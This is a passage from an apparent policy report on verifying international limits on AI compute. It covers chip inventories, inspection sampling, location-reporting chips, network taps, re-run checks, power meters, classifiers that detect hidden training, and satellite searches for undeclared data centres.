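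The agency would need a separate defence against each trick. If inspectors certified the destruction of retired chips, as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, the country could not exaggerate how many it had retired. The exporting country's records would show how many chips it had sent. The IAEA already matches shipments with receipts and sends governments the results twice a year. Serial numbers would expose chips borrowed from another site, since each chip should appear at only one.

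The opening stock is the hardest entry to verify. If the country left 30,000 chips out of its first declaration, they would never enter the ledger, and every later balance would still add up without them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. The agency would have to search for unlisted chips by other means.

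### How many missing chips would matter

A significant quantity of chips could be the number that can carry out a training run of a chosen size before the next count. For a run of 10^25 FLOP and a count every 90 days, the calculation is:

10^25 ÷ (90 × 3.46 × 10^19) ≈ 3,200 reference chips

This figure, unlike the nuclear one, depends on the time between counts. Eight kilograms of plutonium might be enough for a bomb whether it disappeared last week or last year, but a missing chip does more computation the longer it is gone.

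| Size of training run | Counts every 30 days | Counts every 90 days | Counts once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 960 chips | 320 chips | 80 chips |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9,600 chips | 3,200 chips | 790 chips |
| 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 chips | 32,000 chips | 7,900 chips |

An agency that counted more often could therefore tolerate larger gaps, but it would still have to consider how quickly a large loss could do damage. The 12,000 missing chips in the example would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 24 days, so an agency that counted every 90 days might discover the loss only after a training run of that size had finished.

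Another difference is that training does not use chips up. A country that puts plutonium into a bomb cannot return it to the store, but a developer could remove 3,200 chips after one count, use them elsewhere for 80 days and put them back before the next, so that none would be missing at either count. Monitoring between counts would therefore matter even more for chips than it does for much nuclear material.

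### How chips differ from nuclear material

Chips lack the radioactivity that makes nuclear material easy to track. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find because, from a distance, they look like other computer equipment. Inspectors would have to identify chips by labels, electronic checks and records of where they have been.

Chips also become obsolete within years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for far longer. If new chips were twice as fast as the reference chip, 1,600 of them would make a significant quantity instead of 3,200. If algorithms improved threefold in a year, about 1,070 reference chips could do what previously took 3,200. The ledger would therefore need to record computing capacity as well as the number of chips, and the expert board would have to revise the significant quantity regularly. Because chips are replaced quickly, many would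 be recorded as "retired", an entry that is tempting to falsify.

The number of chips is another problem. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. An AI agency might have to account for millions of chips and would have to update its records whenever an owner moved, sold or replaced one.

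Most owners of declared chips would be private companies. One data centre may hold several companies' chips, and other companies may rent them, so an inspection could affect businesses that have no direct dealings with the agency. Inspectors would need agreed limits on what they could see. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into a small number of data centres, where companies could keep owning them and use them remotely. This would reduce the number of sites to inspect, but it would be a lot to ask of companies that had already built their own data centres.

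Cost alone probably would not rule out inspections. Baker roughly estimated the direct cost of checking special verification features on data-centre chips used for large-scale AI development. He put this cost, including interruptions to the sites, at a level similar to or lower than what countries have accepted for nuclear safeguards. The estimate depends on leaving out consumer chips.

### What inspectors would do at a data centre

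The checks could begin before a data centre opened, as they do for nuclear facilities. The IAEA uses a nuclear facility's design to list the equipment that determines what the facility can do. For a data centre, the list would include the power supply, cooling and network connections. If a site had 60 megawatts available for its AI hardware, and each chip needed 1 kilowatt including cooling, it could run about 60,000 chips. An operator that planned to install only 40,000 would have to explain the spare capacity. Inspectors could also look for unlisted rooms and cables while the walls were still open.

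Once the site was running, the operator would keep a list of every chip with its serial number and location in the building. Inspectors would choose entries at random and ask to see those chips. A label is easy to copy, so they would also need an electronic check. Many modern AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a private key, a secret number that lets a chip prove its identity without revealing the number. A dummy would fail that check unless someone had copied a real chip's key. Inspectors would have to use equipment they trusted, because the operator could program its own computers to give the right answers.

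Between visits, seals could show whether anyone had opened a rack, the metal frame that holds the servers. Some nuclear reactors run for 18 months between refuellings, and the IAEA saves a great deal of work by not rechecking the fuel in a core that has stayed under seal since the last inventory. Seals would be less convenient in a data centre because technicians open racks to replace broken parts. The operator could log each repair and keep the broken chip in a monitored store until inspectors had checked it.

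Cameras would help distinguish repairs from removals. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring the chips with cameras and adding perimeter controls to stop smuggling. Cameras at the exits and loading docks would be less intrusive than cameras pointed at the servers, and would cover the movements that affect the count.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 set a precedent for watching the gate. Under the treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The arrangement lasted 13 years, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Chips are much smaller than missiles, so inspectors at a data centre would also have to search smaller vehicles and packages.

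Seals and cameras can provide evidence of tampering but cannot prevent it. The agency would need to respond quickly to a broken seal or a gap in the footage, ideally by sending inspectors before the operator could rearrange the chips. The agency should also make some visits at short notice, even when there is no sign of trouble. If inspectors came on the same date every quarter, a developer could fit the 80-day removal described above between visits.

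### How many chips to check

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip to detect a substantial loss. If a fraction *p* of the listed chips is missing, a random check finds a chip present with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* checks all find chips present is (1 − *p*)^n, so the probability of finding at least one missing is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^n

For a 1% loss and 300 checks, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The method is much weaker for small losses, as the example stock of 520,000 chips illustrates:

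| Chips missing | Share missing | Chance that 300 checks find a loss | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 2.3% | 99.9% | About 130 |
| 5,200 | 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 3,200 | 0.62% | 84% | About 490 |
| 520 | 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |

For the significant quantity of 3,200 chips, about 490 checks would be enough. That is manageable, but the number grows with the country's stock because 3,200 chips become a smaller share of it. A country with 5.2 million chips would need about 4,900 checks. If the agreement banned runs above 10^24 FLOP, the significant quantity would fall to 320 chips, and the number of checks would increase roughly tenfold again.

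The formula assumes that inspectors draw their sample from the entire national list. Suppose the country has 40 data centres and all the missing chips come from one of them. If inspectors visit only 10 sites chosen at random, they have at most a 25% chance of detecting the loss, however many chips they check at each. They would have to visit all 40 or rely on seals and cameras at the sites they don't visit.

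It also assumes that each check works. If dummies fooled inspectors half the time, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding a 1% loss, instead of 95%. More checks can make up for this, but only if some of them can detect the dummies, and reading labels can't expose a dummy with a perfect label.

Some records in a stock this large are bound to be wrong, so a missing chip would be a reason to look further rather than proof of a violation. Inspectors could respond with a full count at the site and a larger sample elsewhere. The agency might also accept less than 95% confidence from one visit. In an example from the IAEA's glossary, inspectors count fresh fuel and check it with a 50% chance of detecting major defects. If the same loss persisted and each visit had an independent 50% chance of finding it, four visits would have a combined chance of about 94%. Detection could take longer, though,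 and the missing chips would be in use between visits.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Tracking a new chip is easier than finding an old one. Scher and Thiergart report that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips. The agency could record each chip there and follow it through packaging and server assembly to the data centre. The sender and receiver would both report the chip's serial number at every handover. If 1,000 chips left a factory and only 990 reached the assembler, the agency would know which 10 were missing and where to start looking.

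Inspectors would also need access to the factories, because a manufacturer could make chips without registering them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes factory inspections among its ten methods for this reason. Inspectors could estimate output and check that the chips met any agreed hardware requirements.

Governments already check on some sensitive goods after they are sold. Wasil and colleagues describe Blue Lantern, a US programme that checks certain arms exports before the government grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery. The programme shows that a seller's responsibility can continue after export, although it covers far fewer items than a chip register would and relies on the buyer's cooperation.

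Scher and Thiergart think that countries could set up a register of chip owners and locations within a year. The main obstacle is political, because countries would have to let inspectors check it. The register would cover new chips from the start, but existing chips only once their owners declared them or someone found them.

### Chips that report their own location

Inspectors could also check chips' locations remotely, which would reduce the number of visits. In the usual design, a server at a known location sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with its private key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further. The owner can make a chip seem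 farther away by delaying the reply but cannot make it seem closer.

The weak point is the private key. Someone who extracted it could put it in another device near the server, and that device would answer while the real chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure against a government with physical access to them. In 2024 they estimated that chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop, and then more than another year to replace a large share of existing chips.

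Technicians could fit existing chips with a small security processor inside a tamper-proof case, which might destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Technicians would need access to each chip, so the agency would still have to find the chips first. Countries would also have to trust that nobody had built a backdoor into the security processor.

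Location reporting is close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States, although the aim is to stop smuggling to China, not to verify a treaty. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, congressional leaders approved attaching it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

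The Act might not lead to chips that report their own location. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a March 2026 version that lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, and a treaty should specify unannounced visits.

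The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

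On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was making its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. A program on the customer's servers sends data to Nvidia, which can produce an inventory and check the integrity of the hardware. The system also uses communication delays to assess location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

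Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has not disclosed penalties for customers that do not comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the cryptographic checks work on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia has not said when the new rule starts or exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

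An international agency would need more than Nvidia's data, which the company collects to help its customers through American export audits. China would have little reason to accept an American company's word about chips in the United States. The agency would have to control the servers that measured the delays and let experts from rival countries examine the hardware and software. Even then, a chip's reports would be most useful for alerting inspectors, who could go and look for the chip if it stopped responding.

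### What earlier inspection systems suggest

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared how past treaties combined inspections with remote monitoring. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. It covers 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The comparison grew out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and produced three findings:

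- Treaties between two countries used inspectors from those countries 95% of the time. Treaties among many countries used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time, about ten times the rate for two-country treaties.
- All 10 clauses that protected national technical means (a country's own surveillance tools, such as satellites) from interference appeared in two-country treaties. So did all seven bans on concealment.
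- Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the treaty countries.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a treaty among many countries should have its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as the main method and site visits as a backup. They would also have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, since countries may be reluctant to accuse a state with a powerful ally.

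The findings describe what countries agreed to, which may differ from what worked best. Treaties among many countries used something other than institutional inspectors slightly more than half the time, so the precedent for an international inspectorate is weaker than the comparison with two-country treaties suggests. The difference in remote monitoring may also reflect what each treaty covered, because cameras and seals suit nuclear facilities that operate for decades. The stronger argument for monitoring chips continuously is technical, because a developer could remove chips and return them between visits.

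Staffing could also be a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The gap would matter most when hiring people to judge models and training code. The agency could train technicians and accountants to read serial numbers, examine seals and balance a ledger.

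## Checking what declared chips were used for

The agency could use an accurate inventory to calculate how much computing a country can do, but not to determine what the chips did. So inspectors would also have to check that the chips did the declared work and nothing else.

### Balancing a year of chip time

The second check can use the same kind of bookkeeping as the inventory, with chip-days in place of chips. Suppose a site has 100,000 reference chips all year, which makes 36.5 million chip-days. Its operator declares the following:

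| Entry | Million chip-days |
|---|---|
| Inference for customers | 20 |
| Training runs | 9 |
| Experiments and testing | 4 |
| Work unrelated to AI | 1 |
| Total declared use | 34 |
| Available | 36.5 |
| Unaccounted for | 2.5 |

The gap of 2.5 million chip-days may be idle time, since chips break down and wait between jobs. It would take 6,850 chips sitting idle for a year to produce it. But at 40% of peak speed, or 3.46 × 10^19 FLOP per chip-day, the chips could instead have done about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden work, more than twice the compute of the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. At 60% of peak speed, the figure would be 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The operator could account for the gap by declaring it as idle time, but inspectors would then have to check that the chips really were idle.

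Even a balance with no gap leaves room for hidden work, because no measurement is exact. If inspectors can measure the site's use only to within 3%, the error covers about 1.1 million chip-days, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days and would disappear inside it. The problem gets worse as the number of chips grows:

| Chips in the balance | Compute covered by a 3% error over a year | Error at which a run of 10^25 FLOP disappears |
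|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.9% |
| 26,000 | 10^25 FLOP | 3% |
| 100,000 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.8% |
| 520,000 | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.15% |

The stock in the last row is the same size as the example country's. With a 3% error, a run twice as large as the threshold in the American state laws could go undetected in its yearly balance. An agreement could still ban smaller runs, but the agency would need other evidence or much better measurements to show that nobody had carried one out.

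More frequent balances would help, up to a point. Over 30 days, a 3% error at the 100,000-chip site could hide only 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would have to be spread over just over three months to stay within that error. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out, and 12 monthly balances have a combined error of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But a meter that always reads 3% low is off by 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP after a year, however often inspectors read it.

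To complete the balance, inspectors need ways to observe what chips do. Baker and colleagues describe three technical methods: security features inside the chips, taps on the network and external sensors. They treat each as a "layer" that could eventually verify compliance without the others, so that a failure in one would not ruin the whole system.

### Security features inside the chip

Some AI chips already have two features that could support verification. Secure boot checks the digital signature on the chip's basic software and blocks anything unapproved from starting. Confidential Computing shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, and can produce a signed statement of which software the chip loaded. An agency could build on these features by requiring chips to keep a signed log of their activities, which inspectors would compare with the declaration under confidential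 conditions. Baker and colleagues think this method could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error.

The difficulty is that a log is only as trustworthy as the chip that produces it. China would have to believe that an American chip contained no backdoor, and the United States would have to believe that China had not altered the chip after buying it. Baker and colleagues list several problems that researchers have yet to solve:

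- checking that a finished chip matches its published design
- developing openly published and thoroughly vetted designs for the security features
- establishing what a program does when its developer has tried to disguise it.

Chipmakers would then have to adopt the new designs, and owners might have to replace chips that were not secure enough.

Cankaya's MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends that researchers largely give up on building chips that two rival countries could both trust. Arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build such electronics for checking nuclear warheads and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits, whereas an AI chip has billions of transistors.

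### Network taps

A large model needs many chips, which constantly exchange data over cables. Users' requests also reach the chips by cable. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Taps are ordinary commercial products. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp the traffic on its trading network.

The traffic in an AI data centre includes trade secrets and private messages, so the taps in Cankaya's design would send inspectors only hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data. Any change to the data produces a different code, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the data. The operator would keep the data. If inspectors later asked about a hash, the operator would have to produce data that matched it, so it could not rewrite its records.

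Inference is easier to monitor than training. A few hundred chips can run a model as a self-contained group, and the cables in and out of that group carry mainly requests, answers and files. A training run may use a whole cluster as one group, so inspectors would have to monitor the cables in and out of the entire cluster or tap the much heavier traffic between its chips. The engineering firm Amodo Design is testing whether simple optical splitters can handle the speeds involved.

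Capturing the traffic is probably easier than using it to verify a declaration. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still need a method for showing from the traffic that a cluster carried out the declared work *and nothing else*. Inspectors would also have to be sure that no data could enter or leave by an untapped route, which requires physical security around the servers.

### Re-running declared work in a trusted cluster

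Hashes can show that an operator has not changed its records, but the records might have been false from the start. Inspectors could test them by repeating some of the work. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Inspectors could pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, load the first, repeat the declared steps with the declared data and code, and check whether the result matches the second. For inference, they could give the declared model a recorded request and compare its answer with the recorded one.

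These checks involve a developer's most valuable secrets, so they would take place in a trusted cluster, a small computing facility that both the inspected country and the inspectors have secured. The developer's model, code and data would be loaded into the cluster, and only a short verdict would leave it. CIVET, a precedent from arms control, analyses measurements of nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail.

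Cankaya would put a trusted cluster, which might need only three server racks, inside each monitored data centre. It would contain at least three separate computer systems: one trusted by the inspected country, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each would rerun the same sample of computation, and a verdict would be released only if all their results matched. The alternative, a few shared clusters elsewhere, would be easier to guard, but companies would have to send their secrets to them.

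Inspectors would have to repeat only a little of the declared work. If the operator of the 100,000-chip site had declared a banned run of 10^25 FLOP as something else, the false records would cover about 0.85% of the 34 million declared chip-days. By the sampling formula used for counting chips, about 350 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, if inspectors sampled in proportion to chip time. They would need about 1,800 checks for a country with 520,000 chips and the same share of declared use. Sampling can only test work that appears in the records, so finding work that the operator left out still depends on the balance.

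An honest re-run may not give exactly the same result, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. Inspectors could accept small differences, but any tolerance leaves some room for false records. Cankaya argues that exact repetition is possible if the operator records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the inference of a 4-billion-parameter model by simulating the rounding, although the program is a proof of concept not yet optimised for speed.

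It is also unclear whether inspectors could recognise code and data that someone had designed to mislead them in a re-run. Baker and colleagues list tests for this as an open problem.

Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the trusted cluster. They let someone prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the data used. A research system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. That is extremely slow, but Cankaya calculates that it may be fast enough for checking a sample of requests. One hundred chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of recorded requests were false. A model 100 times larger would need about 10 times as many chips for the same assurance, if the computation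 needed keeps growing with model size as it has for small models. These proofs also work with whole numbers, so they do not exactly reproduce the rounded decimals that AI chips use.

### Power meters and other sensors

Inspectors could check the total amount of work the chips did by measuring their electricity use. Every operation uses energy, so inspectors could calculate how much electricity the declared work should have needed and compare that with the reading from a meter on the power supply. The operator's software cannot change the meter's reading, and technicians could add meters to existing data centres.

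Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how tightly electricity use limits hidden computation. They ran different kinds of calculation on A100 chips and found that the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, mostly because of the number format. The same amount of electricity can therefore support very different amounts of computation.

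They then calculated the maximum amount of hidden computation that a power meter could fail to rule out. The figures are shares of what the chip could do at peak speed in the declared number format, and each row also includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

| What inspectors know or assume | Upper bound on hidden computation |
|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
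| The energy cost of the declared work, from a re-run at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles one of two realistic AI tasks | 0.071 |
| A narrower range for the power that the chip uses for anything except computing | 0.059 |
| A trusted direct reading of that power | 0.030 |

The first figure is above 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. Real hardware may never reach this worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues showed in a test that at least 0.41 is achievable. The later rows depend on conditions that inspectors cannot yet meet. For example, nobody has a trusted way to observe a chip's clock speed from outside, although an antenna beside the rack might pick it up.

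These results make the 3% error in the yearly balance look optimistic. The reference chip reaches 40% of its peak speed, so a bound of 0.030 of *peak* capacity is 7.5% of its normal output. Across 100,000 chips, that would be 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP a year, more than the gap of 2.5 million chip-days. The comparison is rough, because Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips of an older type and did not extend their bound to whole data centres. Still, an agency with only power meters could not enforce a threshold of 10^25 FLOP at a site this large.

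The engineering is unfinished too. Baker and colleagues call for suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, and better predictions of how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should use.

### Telling training from inference

Some rules require less detail to check. If a country has declared that a site is only for inference, inspectors only need to detect any training there. Training has a recognisable physical pattern in which the chips calculate, exchange results, update the model's weights and start again. Inference doesn't update the weights, and its power use is less regular.

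Four studies from 2026 tested whether a computer program could spot the difference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped an external probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to record the permitted work, then looked for anything that did not resemble it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one power meter for an entire data centre.

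| Study | Data | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% of all work classified correctly | 43–87% classified correctly in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% of all work classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra test |
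| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected, typically within 3 seconds |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of runs detected | At least 87% of runs detected over a day with the best disguise |

The results are impressive for such simple measurements, but false alarms would be a serious problem at scale. Rahman and Tajdari's program misclassified about 3% of other work as training. At a site with 100,000 chips running only inference, that rate would produce about 3,000 false alarms each time inspectors checked every chip. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each chip averaged one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day.

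Inspectors could reduce the number by looking for groups of alarms. A large training run uses thousands of chips together, so simultaneous alarms from connected chips would be much stronger evidence of one than scattered alarms. None of the four studies tested this in a real data centre. Kimpson's recordings also came from a model with only 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models.

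Each method depends on data that inspectors would have to secure. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot alter the chip's readings, which would require better protection than chips have now. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements that could work even if inspectors do not trust the chip or its host computer, but these mainly show how busy a chip is. Kimpson's method needs a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When something was missing from the recording, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which revealed the problem, but a corrupted recording could make it miss training without any warning. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and test the monitor with known training, although Kimpson found that such a test does not expose every fault.

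Disguising training also makes it less efficient. In Gargiulo and Kulp's experiments, disguised training was between 28% and 69% slower. In small-scale tests by Kimpson and colleagues, the only disguise that worked well against the data-centre meter required 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. If this held for large models, a disguised run equivalent to an undisguised run of 10^25 FLOP would take between 560,000 and 1.1 million chip-days. The upper figure is 2.9% of the example site's capacity, close to what a balance with a 3% error could detect. Using the meter and the balance together may therefore be much more effective than using either alone, even though both are imperfect.

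Classification cannot identify the model or its purpose. It would also miss an important part of modern training, because generating practice answers for reinforcement learning is inference. An agreement that limits particular models or uses would still need re-runs or some other detailed check.

### What has been built and what is still proposed

Cankaya's draft, which cites events from May 2026, combines several of these methods into a system that technicians could add to existing data centres. It works roughly as follows:

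1. Taps record hashes of all traffic in and out of each group of servers, and the operator stores the data behind them.
2. The operator lists which hashes belong to which piece of work.
3. Inspectors choose some hashes at random, at any later date.
4. The operator puts the matching data into the trusted cluster, which checks the hashes, repeats the work and tests whether it followed the rules.
5. The inspectors and the operator receive the same short verdict.

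An operator that could not produce the data would fail the check outright. If a re-run gave a different result, inspectors would investigate, since the cause might be a false record or a technical fault. Because the records remain available, inspectors could also recheck old work with better software, so a cheating operator would have to guess what future software might find.

The design includes an optional check for hidden work. Inspectors fill a computer's memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. A computer that returns the right data in time has no room left for a secret model. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their built-in drives would take hours, so the operator would lose some computing time.

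Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. These are targets for a system that nobody has built. Many of the parts exist, but the combination does not:

| Method | Built or tested | Still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Secure boot and Confidential Computing in commercial chips | Activity logs that rival governments both trust |
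| Network taps | Commercial taps; a research device that removes hidden signals from network traffic | Taps that withstand tampering by a government |
| Re-running work | Exact re-runs and mathematical proofs for small models | Trusted clusters for AI; routine re-runs of frontier training |
| Power meters | Energy measurements on individual chips | Secured meters with a known error for a whole data centre |
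| Classification | Tests on single chips and on servers with up to eight | Tests in a working data centre |

Harack, Trager and colleagues are fairly optimistic about closing these gaps. Their report *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that countries could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort (its summary of different agreements assumes five). One way would be to install simple, purpose-built verification devices in data centres and set up a "mutually verified data center", a larger version of the trusted cluster. The researchers are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

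Harack and colleagues deliberately based their forecast on pessimistic assumptions. They suppose that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms will improve rapidly, and that rules may have to cover even secret military uses. These assumptions make the conclusion stronger, but it is still a judgement about engineering work that mostly hasn't been done. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that countries could evade the chip features, taps and sensors until research has made substantial progress.

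The measurements published in 2026 support both views. Programs can recognise training on a single chip surprisingly well, but power meters are a poor guide to total computation. Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to defeat the proposed systems. A useful first pilot would be to balance the chip-days of one cooperative data centre for several months and publish the error. Negotiators could then set a threshold that inspectors can check.

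## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Inspectors can only seal, count and re-run work at sites they know about. A country that left 30,000 chips out of its first declaration could pass every check described so far, so the agency would also have to search for undeclared chips and data centres. It could do much of this by buying satellite images, requesting records that companies and governments already keep, and reading what people publish, without relying on secret sources.

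### The ten methods proposed in 2024

Wasil and colleagues drew up a useful starting list of ten methods in 2024. They grouped them by what each one needs:

| What the method needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Little or no access to the country | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence |
| Permission from the country | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
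| Rules on chip design | Chips that report their location, chips that report unauthorised use |

The methods in the first row matter most for undeclared sites, because a country hiding a data centre will not invite inspectors into it. Wasil and colleagues supported these methods with precedents. Economists, for example, have compared China's reported growth with its electricity use and suggested that the growth figures were too high. In the United States, one bank's report of suspicious transactions exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. Indirect records can expose a false account, but neither case involved computer hardware.

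Later work by Baker and colleagues gives satellite images and public information a smaller role, as "less robust" supplements to their six layers of verification. Three of the layers are the technical methods for monitoring chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Since 2024, researchers have tested several methods from the first row on real buildings and shipments, so the methods' errors are now easier to judge.

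### What satellite images show

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its map of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories:

- cooling units with large fans, on the roof or beside the building
- rows of backup generators, usually diesel
- an electrical substation, which in China is often inside a building of its own.

Analysts can also roughly estimate how much power a site can use from its cooling units, since nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Epoch AI's analysts count the units and their fans, then work out the cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building implied almost exactly the same figure.

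The method fails if analysts misidentify the equipment. They mistook one type of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, and so first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. Some Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

Images are particularly good for checking claims about construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 its builder announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion around August. In Memphis, aerial photographs from early 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, which had permits for 15. The company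 removed the extra turbines after public complaints.

In both cases, analysts already knew where to look. The Federation considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, partly because recent, detailed ones are expensive. Prices start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost at least $144 million. The agency could narrow the search with free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Their 10-metre pixels are too coarse to show a fan but can show freshly cleared land.

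Infrared images show heat. Wasil and colleagues think these images are particularly promising for finding concealed sites because the heat from chips is hard to mask, but they note that an owner could put a site underground or release its heat into a large body of water. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started running, but a country could keep drones away. Krawec lists thermal and radar images from satellites as a subject for further research.

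### What outsiders can already see

Epoch AI's map is the best available test of how much a determined outsider can find. It began in November 2025 with 13 of the largest American sites. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide because the world total is itself estimated from chip sales.

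Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and looks for the largest ones first, so not all of the missing half is hidden. An agency with more staff and a legal right to records could cover more.

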